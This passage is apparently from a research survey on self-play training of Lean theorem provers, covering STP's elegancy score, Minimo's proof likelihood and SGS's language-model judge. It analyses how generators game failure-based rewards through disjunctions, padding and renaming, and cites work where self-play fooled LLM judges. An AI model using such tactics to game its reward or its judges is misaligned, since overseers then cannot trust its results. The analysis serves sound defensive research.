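    n^2 = n + 5 ∨ n^3 = 2 ∨ n ≤ n^2 ∨ 7 * n = 3 := sorry

-- Redundant hypotheses
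example (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x^3 + 2*x ≤ 9) (h2 : x ≠ -4) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := sorry

-- Nested quantifiers
example : ∀ a : ℕ, ∃ b : ℕ, ∀ c : ℕ, ∃ d : ℕ, a + c = b + d := sorry

-- Large numerals
example (x : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ x) :
    48611907 + 48611907 * x^2 ≤ 48611907 * (1 + x)^2 := sorry

-- Renamed definitions
example (f : ℕ → ℕ) (hf : ∀ n, f n = n + n) (n : ℕ) :
    f (f n) = 4 * n := sorry
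```

In the "or" example, n ≤ n² is always true and the other three alternatives are always false. The hypotheses `h1` and `h2` are not needed to prove the inequality below them. The statement with nested quantifiers (`∀` means "for every" and `∃` means "there is") can be proved with a trivial choice, b = 0 and d = a + c. Dividing by 48,611,907 gives back the familiar inequality, and `f` just means doubling. A good prover would solve all six. A generator would need to make them longer or combine several kinds to get much reward from them.

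The definition has to be loose enough to cover every kind. A long "and" statement corresponds to several short statements instead of one. When a long statement uses "or" or has redundant hypotheses, the short version is often stronger, so the definition need only require that a proof of the short version leads easily to a proof of the long one.

Language models other than Lean provers are also sensitive to the form of a problem. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) tested language models on 1,108 questions in four areas of reasoning and found that they often fail on logically equivalent but obfuscated versions of tasks they handle well in standard form.

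### The arithmetic of joined claims

A generator can raise its reward for prover failure without any new idea by joining claims with "and". If the prover proves each claim independently with probability 0.9, and an attempt counts only if it proves all of them, the solve rate for m claims is 0.9ᵐ. The last column gives the average reward under a solve-rate floor with eight attempts.

| Claims joined | Solve rate s | 1 − s | Average reward with an 8-attempt floor |
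|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The solve-rate floor limits the gain from joining claims, since a statement with 40 claims earns no more reward on average than a single claim. But a statement of the best length still earns more than six times as much as a single claim. If the prover's success rate rises to 0.99 per claim, the generator can recover the same reward by joining about 130 claims, if they fit within the length limit.

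It is a strong assumption that the prover's failures on different claims are independent. If the claims are so alike that the prover proves either all of them or none, proving ten is no harder than proving one. Failures could also be spread out so that nearly every attempt misses some claim, which would make proving all ten harder than independence predicts.

A simple defense is to have a program split an "and" statement into its parts and give the prover eight attempts at each. If each attempt has a 0.9 chance of success, all eight attempts at a part will fail only once in 100 million times, so the prover will almost certainly prove all twenty parts. The reward in the table exists only because a single attempt has to prove every part.

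Other ways of joining claims are harder to undo. In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) started from 75 inequalities they had proved in Lean. They copied each one with new variable names, then combined the copy with the original by multiplying or adding them. A person who can prove the original should have little trouble with the result. They made a second set by transforming the variables, for example by squaring them.

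DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's average success rate per attempt fell from 50% on the originals to 25% on the altered versions. Although 25% equals 0.5 × 0.5, an average over many problems need not follow the rule for a single problem, and some of the altered versions were not joined copies.

Another prover, Goedel-Prover-SFT, did far worse than the rule suggests. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved about 12 of 25 originals based on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, so its chance of success per attempt was probably at least 1 in 32 for most of those 12. Two independent successes would then occur together at least about once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, 3,200 attempts should have been enough for most of the joined versions, but the prover solved only 1 of 25.

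The likely reason is that Lean can split an "and" mechanically but not a product, so the prover has to identify the two separate inequalities that the product comes from. Zhao and colleagues found that most provers instead used `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for inequalities, to reduce the problem to a sum of squares. The models they tested with the proof of the original in the prompt still had difficulty.

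Further training on about 8,000 proofs of altered problems raised Goedel-Prover-SFT's success rate from 4% to 56% on the joined versions of inequalities used to build the training set. But it improved very little on altered versions of other inequalities. A prover trained on a generator's joined statements might likewise learn to prove those statements without learning to separate joined claims.

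Rewording the altered inequalities recovered some of the lost success. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 37.3% of them when Olejniczak and colleagues used all 64 attempts on the original wording, and 45.5% when they divided the attempts between that wording and seven new ones. On the unaltered inequalities, dividing the attempts lowered the success rate slightly, from 66.7% to 64.7%. This pattern would be expected if part of the altered problems' difficulty lay in their form.

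### Why "or" keeps a statement provable

A generator working under a solve-rate floor has to make its statements harder without making them false. Joining claims with "or" is safer for this than joining them with "and". If A is true, "A or B" is true whether or not B is, and a proof of A becomes a proof of "A or B" in one step, whereas "A and B" is false if B is false. Suppose each claim a generator writes has an independent 90% chance of being true. Ten claims joined by "and" form a true statement only 35% of the time, so about two-thirds of such statements earn no reward. If the same claims are joined by "or", only one has to be true.

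Extra alternatives also give the prover more to search. Suppose only one of eight alternatives is provable, and the prover picks one at random. If it proves the provable one 90% of the times it picks it, its solve rate is 0.11 and the generator's reward is 0.89. A real prover would do better by ruling out obviously false alternatives. Sometimes no single alternative holds for every value, and the prover must also work out which one applies in which case.

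Adding alternatives with "or" can backfire, because an easy one gives the prover a new way to succeed. The generator gains only from alternatives that look plausible but don't lead to a proof. Adding any number of redundant hypotheses also keeps a true statement true, because "if H, then C" means the same as "C, or not H".

This is reasoning from logic, not a reported finding. Bailey and colleagues saw a generator drift towards long disjunctions (statements joined by "or"), but they did not test whether it drifted for this reason.

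### The Obfuscated Natural Number Game

Renaming is the easiest obfuscation to study on its own because it leaves the logic unchanged. Li (*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, 2026) applied it to the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players prove basic facts about addition, multiplication and order from a few axioms. According to *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), the game represents a basic level of skill with Lean.

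Li used 68 problems from the game and scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. A program replaced each character with probability λ^2.5, where λ is a noise level from 0 to 1, and inserted and deleted characters at lower rates. At λ = 0.2 it replaced about 2% of the characters, at λ = 0.6 about 28%, and at λ = 1 all of them. The prompt included the scrambled definitions, all earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, so the model had everything it needed for a proof.

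Five models attempted every problem five times at each of six noise levels. Two were general models and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Li then tested whether accuracy and response time differed between noise levels. A p-value below 0.05 means that differences this large would be unlikely if the names had no effect.

| Model | Type | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
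|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Reasoning, trained for Lean | 0.31 | below 0.0001 |

Scrambled names lowered the accuracy of both general models and slowed all five models. The test detected no change in the reasoning models' accuracy, but this does not establish Li's conclusion that it stayed the same, because a change could have been too small or too irregular to detect. GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 in particular is compatible with a real effect. Response times may have increased simply because models usually split random strings into more tokens than familiar words, and so have more to read and write.

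For the two general models, the result shows that surface form alone can lower the solve rate and so raise a reward for failure. Renaming would raise the reward much less against the reasoning models, though their slower responses could still lead to some failures. Bailey and colleagues limited each sequence to 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model that needs more text to handle strange names may reach that limit on some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

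In the study, a program scrambled the names at random and no model was rewarded for making the problems harder, so the results do not show what a trained generator would do. A trained generator could find wordings that hurt a prover more than random renaming does. It could also leave names alone, since a generator that writes single statements about Mathlib can't rename the library and has to introduce each new name through a hypothesis, as in the doubling example. The Natural Number Game is also a narrow test because it covers only elementary problems about natural numbers, and the renaming left their logical structure intact.

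## Proof length as a test of real difficulty

Padding makes a statement longer without giving the prover much more to prove, whereas a deep theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem can have a short statement and a very long proof. A training program can therefore divide the length of each conjecture's proof by the length of its statement, and discard the conjectures with the lowest ratios.

### How STP selects conjectures

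STP uses this ratio as one of several filters. A single language model serves as both generator and prover, with a different prompt for each role. Dong and Ma prepared it to be a generator by training it on pairs of theorems that come from the same file of a proof library and whose proofs share a lemma. The model learned to write the second theorem from the lemma, the first theorem and its proof.

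Each round of self-play then has six steps:

1. The program chooses a seed, which is a statement from the fixed dataset that the prover has already proved, and a lemma from its proof. Some prompts contain a trivial lemma instead, which leaves the generator free to go in any direction.
2. The generator writes conjectures, and the program keeps a random selection no larger than the number of dataset statements that remain unproved.
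3. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement.
4. The program keeps conjectures with a solve rate above 0 and at most 1/4, which means one to eight accepted proofs. At least one proof must use the lemma from the prompt.
5. It removes the 20% of these conjectures with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length.
6. It assigns weights to the rest and trains the generator on them.

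The weights counter a different problem, the conjectures' tendency to collapse into one topic. In early experiments, the generator came to write mostly algebraic manipulations, even from seeds about number theory. The program therefore matches each unproved statement in the dataset to the most similar conjecture, using the model's internal representations of both. A conjecture's weight is proportional to its number of matches, capped at about three times the average weight. If three unproved statements match conjecture A and one matches conjecture B, A gets three times B's weight. A conjecture without a match gets zero weight. Without the cap, these weights would minimize the Wasserstein distance between the conjectures and the unproved statements, which measures how far one collection would have to shift to match the other.

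The prover wrote 241 million Lean proofs for the dataset and 3.6 million conjectures. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems, 23.9% of the problems in ProofNet, a collection of college-level statements, and 8 of 644 Putnam competition problems. In early 2025, these were the best published results for provers that write a whole proof at once. By October 2025, *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a system for shortening Lean proofs, listed the newer Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 as state of the art.

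The conjectures contributed to these results. When Dong and Ma left the proofs of conjectures out of the final training, the miniF2F score with 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3%. But they published no run without the length filter, so nobody knows how much of the gain, if any, came from the filter.

### The elegancy score

Dong and Ma call the ratio the elegancy score:

E = (length of the shortest accepted proof) / (length of the statement).

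Here are two invented conjectures and one real theorem, with lengths in characters:

| Statement | Statement length | Shortest proof found | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compact conjecture | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |
| A padded conjecture | 900 | 450 | 0.5 |
| 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x from 0 to 1 | 76 | 14 | 0.18 |

The first two rows score as intended. The third, the small Lean theorem proved by `nlinarith [h0]`, has the lowest score even though its statement contains little padding, because its proof is so easy. A low E can therefore mean either a bloated statement or an easy theorem. This ambiguity does little harm, since a generator that is supposed to write hard conjectures should produce neither.

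The score works well against some kinds of obfuscation and not at all against others. Suppose a claim takes 100 characters to state and 150 to prove, so that E is 1.5. Joining ten such claims with "or" makes a statement of about 1,000 characters, but proving one claim is enough, so E falls to about 0.15. Redundant hypotheses and large numerals lower E in the same way. But joining the ten claims with "and" makes both the statement and the proof ten times as long, so E stays at 1.5 while the solve rate falls and the failure reward rises.

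One sample output in Dong and Ma's appendix has this form. It assumes that a, b and c are positive and sum to 1, and it joins two claims with "and":

- a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4
- 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4

Since a + b + c = 1, the second claim reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4. The first simplifies to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c ≥ 3/4, which is true because each term is greater than 1. Dong and Ma use the example to illustrate the output format and don't say whether it passed the filter.

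A short conjecture can also be pointless. Given the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, the STP generator produced the conjecture that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma suggest that the conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory, but they concede that it is unusual and its bound is not tight.

### What a relative cutoff leaves behind

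The filter removes the same share of every batch, however many obfuscated conjectures the batch contains. Suppose 600 of 1,000 conjectures are obfuscated and all 600 score lower than the other 400. Removing the lowest 200 leaves 400 obfuscated conjectures among 800, so half of the generator's training examples are still obfuscated. If none of the 1,000 were obfuscated, the filter would discard 200 good conjectures.

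Repeated filtering could still help. If the next 1,000 conjectures have the same mix as the surviving 800, removing another 200 lowers the obfuscated share from 50% to 37.5%. However, obfuscation also makes an easy fact more likely to fall within STP's range of low solve rates. If obfuscated conjectures are twice as likely as plain ones to reach the filter, a generator that starts with 20% obfuscated conjectures falls to 17% after one round, but one that starts with 30% rises to 33%. Above a starting share of 25%, the obfuscated share grows every round, even though the filter ranks the conjectures perfectly.

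A fixed cutoff, such as E ≥ 1, would remove all 600 obfuscated conjectures in the example if they all scored below 1. But the right cutoff depends on the subject and on the tactics available to the prover. Dong and Ma disabled several powerful tactics in their Isabelle experiments to save computing time, so many theorems probably needed longer proofs. A relative cutoff adjusts to such differences.

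### What makes a proof long or short

A single tactic such as `ring`, `simp` or `linarith` can replace dozens of manual steps, according to *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which describes another Lean prover. One of Dong and Ma's seeds is the theorem that a² + b² + c² ≤ 1/4 + a³ + b³ + c³ for non-negative a, b and c that sum to 1. Its proof is one call to `nlinarith` with seven hints. The tactic computes how to combine the hints, but E doesn't include that computation.

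A designer could instead measure the full proof that Lean's kernel checks, but tactics often generate long kernel proofs, so automation then causes the opposite error. Aryal (2026) measured such proofs in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. They were longer than Mathlib's, mostly because they used more automation.

Lemmas and definitions also shorten a written proof. *Compression is all you need* (2026) compares the written length of Mathlib's entries with their length after expanding everything they refer to. The expanded length grows roughly exponentially with an entry's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of references below it. A one-line proof can rest on a very long argument elsewhere in the library. Written length may be the right measure for training, since a trivial consequence of a hard theorem shouldn't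 earn credit for the theorem's difficulty.

But checking many cases can make a shallow proof long. Dong and Ma include a proof that 24 divides p² − q² for primes p ≥ q ≥ 5. A prime above 3 can leave eight remainders on division by 24, and the proof checks all 64 combinations for p and q. Eight cases would be enough, because the square of each remainder leaves remainder 1 on division by 24. Lean's syntax lets the prover handle the 64 cases in a few lines. A prover that wrote out every case would make E many times larger without adding an idea.

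The shortest proof found may also be much longer than the shortest one that exists. *ProofOptimizer* attributes many provers' needlessly long proofs to training that rewards only correctness. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. STP discourages long proofs by giving shorter ones more weight in training. A designer could also run a proof shortener before calculating E.

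The number of accepted proofs also biases the score. Suppose half of the accepted proofs of a conjecture have 300 characters and half have 600. If the prover finds only one proof, its expected length is 450 characters. If it finds eight, the shortest almost certainly has 300. A conjecture that the prover rarely solves therefore scores about 1.5 times as high on average, even if obscure wording is the only reason it is rarely solved.

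Proof length also varies with who wrote the proof and why. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-generated Lean libraries with three human-written ones, including Mathlib. The median proof had 22 to 49 tokens in the AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. Statement lengths differed less, with medians of 44 to 49 tokens in the AI-generated libraries and 31 to 35 in the human-written ones. A ratio of proof length to statement length would therefore probably favor many of the AI-written theorems, although the medians are only a rough guide to that ratio. Purpose may explain part of the gap, because the Mathlib community's archive of one-off proofs resembles the AI-generated libraries in proof structure.

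### Does the ratio track what mathematicians value?

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested the ratio on Mathlib using three signs that mathematicians value a theorem: its file's documentation lists it as a main result, a curated list includes it, or it has a name. In pairs of theorems from the same subfield, one with a given sign and one without it, the ratio ranked the valued theorem higher 67% to 69% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a combination of many features of the statement and proof achieved 78% to 83%.

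The ratio is thus informative but weak on its own. Gangloff gives counterexamples in both directions. A routine calculation may take many lines even though its result is short to state, and Euclid proved in only a few lines that there are infinitely many primes.

These figures are only indirect evidence about obfuscated conjectures, since reviewers check everything that enters Mathlib. Gangloff's harder test is more relevant. A language model wrote dull variants of valued theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and the test measured how often the combined features identified the original. Features based on the preceding text in the file partly gave the answer away. Without them, the remaining features identified the original in 33% of cases, compared with 21% by chance.

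### Why proof length has no computable limit

Proof length has no computable limit based on the length of the statement, because such a limit would make it possible to decide which statements are provable. E therefore has no computable maximum for statements of a given length.

Once the checker has accepted a proof, it is possible in principle to find the shortest one by checking every shorter text, because there are only finitely many. In practice, there are too many to check. If the accepted proof has 300 characters and each can be any of 100 symbols, there are 100²⁹⁹ texts of 299 characters alone.

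An extremely long proof doesn't guarantee depth either. A logician could use a method of Gödel's to write a Lean statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ characters". If Lean is consistent, the statement is true, because a shorter proof would make both the statement and its negation provable. It is also provable, by checking that no shorter text proves it. E would be astronomically high, but only because the statement refers to its own proof length.

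### Proof likelihood in Minimo

Minimo, the system of Poesia and colleagues, doesn't use length. It measures a theorem's difficulty by how unlikely the current prover was to choose the steps of the proof it found. If the prover gives step i the probability pᵢ, the log-likelihood of an n-step proof is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

A lower log-likelihood for the proof means a harder theorem. Ten routine steps with probability 0.95 each have a combined probability of 0.60 and a log-likelihood of −0.5. Three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a combined probability of 0.008 and a log-likelihood of −4.8. The theorem with the shorter proof is therefore rated far harder, because its proof contains one step that the prover would rarely try. Poesia and colleagues found that less likely proofs tended to take longer to find.

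This measure can make a theorem look hard when E makes it look easy. One example is the earlier statement that a 250-digit product of two primes has a factor below a given bound. The statement contains about 375 digits, and its proof contains a factor of about 125 digits, so E is only about a third. But a prover that guesses the digits has a chance of about 1 in 10¹²⁵ of writing that factor, so the theorem is extremely hard by likelihood, though neither measure shows whether it is worth proving.

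The likelihood of a single proof can also exaggerate a theorem's difficulty, because the theorem may have many proofs. If a prover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing each of 100 different proofs, it succeeds in about one attempt in ten, but the likelihood of any one proof makes the theorem look far harder.

Minimo's model has only about 8.5 million parameters, which start at random values. A grammar of the formal language restricts its output to well-formed conjectures. The prover then searches up to 1,000 positions in a tree of possible proof steps for each conjecture. After each round, the program labels the 10% of theorems with the least likely proofs "hard", the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial" and the rest "easy". The generator trains on each theorem and its label, so the program can later prompt it for hard ones. Like STP's cutoff, these labels are relative, so some theorems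 are labeled "hard" even when the whole batch is easy to prove.

At first the prover proved only about 10% to 20% of the conjectures, so Minimo also learns from failed searches. For example, the generator might propose the false statement 2 + 1 = 0. While searching for a proof, the prover derives 2 + 1 = 3 from the axioms. The program takes this result as a new goal, removes the steps its proof doesn't need, and keeps the statement if it is new. This method, called hindsight relabeling, can extract hundreds of true statements with proofs from one search, and both the generator and the prover train on them.

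Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three domains. The generated theorems came to need longer proofs:

| Domain | Average proof steps, first to last round | Longest proof, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 to 5.00 | 4 to 9 |

The prover also got better at proving human-written theorems it had not trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from the Natural Number Game. For example, only the final arithmetic prover could prove from the axioms that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1. The main part of its proof took 12 steps, while a human proof takes 7. Without relabeling, the provable conjectures became easy in all three domains, and in arithmetic many were versions of 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions.

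Even with relabeling, the harder conjectures were mostly longer and more complicated. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the last round was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))),

where e is the identity element, which changes nothing when multiplied. Removing the redundant factors of e turns the conclusion into e = (g⁻¹)², which is the assumption. The proof took nine steps because the prover had to remove the padding one piece at a time. Poesia and colleagues attribute this drift to Minimo's fixed library. The system can't save a theorem as a lemma or introduce a definition, so it has no way to state a deep result briefly.

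### Conjectures without a proof

E and proof likelihood have values only after the checker has accepted a proof, so false statements, independent statements and true theorems that the prover missed get no score. Relabeling gives Minimo a score for 2 + 1 = 3, but not for 2 + 1 = 0.

If a designer filled the gap by treating an unproved conjecture as if its shortest proof were infinitely long or had a likelihood of zero, false and independent statements would count as the hardest and earn the highest reward, just as they do under the simple failure reward. STP avoids this by applying its solve-rate floor before it calculates E.

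## A judge of statement quality in a long self-play run

SGS uses a language model to judge whether a conjecture is worth proving, which neither the length of a proof nor its likelihood shows. This judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide, scores each conjecture for clarity and for relevance to the target problem that prompted it. Their run without the Guide is the most direct evidence so far that a generator can drift into obfuscated statements.

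### How the judge enters the reward

SGS builds its generator, prover and judge from the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The targets are the 3,323 Lean problems that survived the negation check and the GPT-5 Mini labels. In each round, the generator writes one conjecture for every target that is still unsolved, and the prover makes eight attempts at it. The generator's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_judge.

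The first factor is 1 − s, where s is the conjecture's solve rate, but it is zero if s is below a floor or among the highest 30% in the batch.

The judge gives three scores:

| Score | Range | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0 to 5 | Unrelated and trivial, or a renamed copy of the target | Proving the conjecture would make the target dramatically easier |
| Complexity of the conclusion | 0 to 4 | One clear claim | Many largely unrelated claims joined by "or", or deeply nested logic |
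| Redundancy | 0 or 1 | The proof needs every assumption | Some assumptions are unnecessary |

If the complexity is 3 or 4, R_judge is zero. Otherwise

R_judge = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

which is at most 8.

Suppose the target is the inequality a² + b² + c² ≤ 1/4 + a³ + b³ + c³, for non-negative a, b and c that sum to 1. Here are two invented conjectures with the same assumptions, both true:

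- Clean: 4(ab + bc + ca) ≤ 1 + 9abc.
- Disjunctive: a² + b² + c² ≤ 1, or a³ = 2, or abc ≥ 5, or a + b < c − 7.

The clean conjecture is a form of Schur's inequality, and the target follows from it in a few lines, because a² + b² + c² − a³ − b³ − c³ equals ab + bc + ca − 3abc when the variables sum to 1. In the disjunctive conjecture, the first alternative always holds and the other three never do. Suppose that the prover proves the clean conjecture in three of eight attempts and the disjunctive one in only one. (A real generator would need a longer list to confuse a good prover this much.)

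| | Clean | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − s | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Relevance | 5 | 2 |
| Complexity | 0 | 4 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 |
| R_judge | 8 | 0 |
| Reward with the judge | 5.0 | 0 |
| Reward without the judge | 0.625 | 0.875 |

Without the judge, the disjunctive conjecture earns more. The rule that sets R_judge to zero matters because a disjunction with a relevance of 5 would otherwise score 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and earn 3.5.

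Bailey and colleagues made the judge by fine-tuning a copy of the model on 2,048 outputs from GPT-4.1 mini, so that it would reliably write its scores in the right format. They then kept it fixed while the generator and prover trained.

### What happened without the judge

When R_judge was removed, the generator trained on R_solve alone. At about 4 million generated outputs, it began to produce many more conjectures that the prover could prove. The share of its conjectures whose conclusions were statements connected by "or" rose to nearly 100% according to the study's text, or to over 80% according to a figure caption, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target problems. With R_judge in place, the conjectures kept roughly the same length and share of "or" conclusions as the target problems.

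This drift happened under a solve-rate floor, so every conjecture that earned a reward was provable. A negation check would have removed none of them, and a witness proof would only have shown again that they were provable.

The extra conjectures gave the prover more to train on, but it solved fewer targets than the prover in the full system. A designer who tracked only the number of provable conjectures would have concluded that the generator was improving. One plausible explanation is that the prover mainly learned to find the provable clause in a long list, which helps little with targets that seldom contain such a list.

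A run that stopped at 3 million outputs would have ended before the collapse into disjunctions. The full system had solved more targets than the version without a judge at every point in training, including before the collapse, so the collapse can't explain the whole difference. The relevance score may have helped from the start, but no run tested relevance and complexity separately.

### What the other variants show

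Bailey and colleagues tested two more variants. In one, the generator stayed frozen, much as AlphaProof used a fixed model to write variations. In the other, the generator trained without seeing any target. They prompted it to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics and used no judge.

| Variant | Target in the prompt | Generator trained | Judge | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
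| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most, with a fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No judge | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Fewer than with no judge, but more than the prover alone |
| No target in the prompt | No | Yes | No | No more than the prover alone |
| Prover alone | – | – | – | Full SGS has a 7% higher fitted limit |

The frozen generator could not drift, but as the prover improved, it learned to solve most of the generator's conjectures, which left fewer to train on each round. The generator that had collapsed into disjunctions still gave better results than the frozen one, so in this experiment obfuscation was less harmful than not training the generator at all.

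The variant without targets wrote many difficult but provable conjectures, but they did not help with the target problems. Both this variant and the one with no judge trained on R_solve alone, so the difference between them comes from the prompt. The version with no judge achieved more than half of SGS's gain over the prover alone, whether the 7% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Showing the generator an unsolved target therefore contributed more than the judge did.

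### A prover that repeats itself

The reward also depends on how varied the prover's attempts are. Bailey and colleagues normally trained the prover only on accepted proofs. In another run they used CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares attempts at the same statement. If one attempt in eight succeeds, CISPO gives it a weight of about 2.6 and each failed attempt about −0.4, before other adjustments.

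Under CISPO, the prover's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly. If there are two natural ways to try to prove a conjecture and only one works, a varied prover might choose the right one in three attempts out of eight. A prover that always makes the same choice succeeds in all eight attempts or in none, and the generator gets no reward in either case.

Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, so the generator had almost no reward to learn from, and the system reached essentially the same limit as CISPO without a generator. The judge could not help because it only multiplies a reward that was already zero. Bailey and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus, or a penalty for moving away from the original model, could make such methods usable in self-play.

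A solve rate depends on the prover's behavior as well as the statement's difficulty. If the prover becomes too uniform, the generator can lose its reward even for good conjectures.

### Comparisons with STP and a larger model

On the same targets, SGS overtook STP after about 1 million generated outputs. Bailey and colleagues ran STP's published code with the learning rate that had worked best for expert iteration, the method STP uses to train its prover. The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because STP also differs from SGS in its prompts, conjecture selection and prover training.

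Bailey and colleagues describe their training as significantly longer than that of earlier work. It ran for 200 rounds, compared with STP's 48, but may not have generated more tokens. Dong and Ma report that STP's training in Lean generated 51.3 billion tokens. SGS's 8 million outputs could contain at most about 66 billion under its limit on sequence length, and probably contained far fewer. SGS used its budget on a much smaller set of problems, which let the generator go through many more updates. It is therefore a better test of slow drift than one would expect from the number of tokens.

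After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter SGS prover had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues offer this comparison only as a reference point. It does not show that the smaller model had become the better prover, because its total counts every target it solved at any point in training, after hundreds of attempts at the hard ones.

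### How much the judge added

The limits of 67.1% and 65.5% are extrapolations. Bailey and colleagues fitted the share of targets solved after C generated outputs to the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ),

where R₀ is the starting share and A is the limit that the curve approaches as C grows. C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the rise. The difference between the two values of A is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

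They tested the fit by repeating it 100 times on random halves of the main run's data, and the fitted limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They warn against drawing conclusions from smaller differences between limits. The gap of 1.6 points is larger, but both limits are uncertain. If each has an independent error of 1.1 points, their difference has an error of about 1.6 points, the same size as the gap. Removing the last 30% of the main run's data also lowered its fitted limit by 1.6%.

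These checks measure only the uncertainty of fitting a curve to one run. A second run with different random samples could differ by more than that, and the study reports no repeated runs. The full system's steady lead over the version without a judge is somewhat better evidence than the fitted limits. But points along one run are not independent, because an early lead tends to persist.

The change in the form of the conjectures, a rise from under 10% to over 80%, is far too large to be measurement error. The study is therefore strong evidence that a generator can drift into obfuscation under a solve-rate floor, though a single run can't show how often this happens. It is much weaker evidence that a judge substantially improves the prover.

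The rubric explicitly gives zero reward to disjunctions of unrelated clauses. This matches the failure in the run without a judge so closely that the rubric was probably written with that failure in mind. Unsurprisingly, the generator wrote few disjunctions when it was penalized for them. Preventing a known failure is useful, but it doesn't show that the judge would catch a new one.

Other researchers can check these results because Bailey and colleagues have published the target problems and the code, with a separate script for each variant. They state that every experiment can run on one machine with eight H200 GPUs. *CompassPlay* has since used the SGS reward as a baseline in an adapted version of the system.

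### Obfuscation that the rubric allows

The rubric penalizes "and" much less than "or". A statement that joins three or four claims on the same theme with "and" has a complexity of 2 and loses two points out of eight. A single claim that the prover proves in 90% of attempts, with a relevance of 5 and no other faults, earns 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If four such claims fail independently, the joined statement has a solve rate of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and earns 0.34 × 6, or about 2.1. Joining them therefore multiplies the reward by 2.6 even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly. The rubric has no level for a list of ten related claims, so the judge would have to score one without guidance.

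Redundant assumptions lower the score by only one point, so adding them to a conjecture that would otherwise score 8 benefits the generator if it raises 1 − s by more than one-seventh. Large numerals and renamed definitions carry no separate penalty. A short, clear statement unrelated to the target still scores at least 3, because it gets two points for its simple conclusion and one for having no redundant assumptions.

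None of these weaknesses led to a visible collapse in the main run, where lengths stayed close to those of the target problems. The average judge score also held steady while the solve-rate part of the reward rose, which suggests that the generator was not improving its reward by fooling the judge. But the average would also have held steady if the judge had been giving high scores to weak conjectures from the start. To check this, a person or a model with a different rubric would need to read conjectures from the late rounds.

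### Can a generator learn to please the judge?

Several experiments from 2026 trained models against language-model judges and checked the results by other means. In most of them, the judges assessed answers rather than mathematical statements, so the experiments are relevant to SGS only by analogy.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Self-play raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou trained the model against three judges from different families and required all of them to agree, the share of wrong answers they accepted still rose from 41% to 73%.

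Zhou's one successful change was to make the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the answer being judged. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the solution. This remedy doesn't carry over easily to SGS because a target theorem, unlike an arithmetic problem with one answer, may have many useful lemmas. A good conjecture need not resemble the one the judge would have written.

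A generator that fooled the SGS judge could earn rewards for irrelevant or ugly statements but not for false ones, so SGS is less exposed in that respect.

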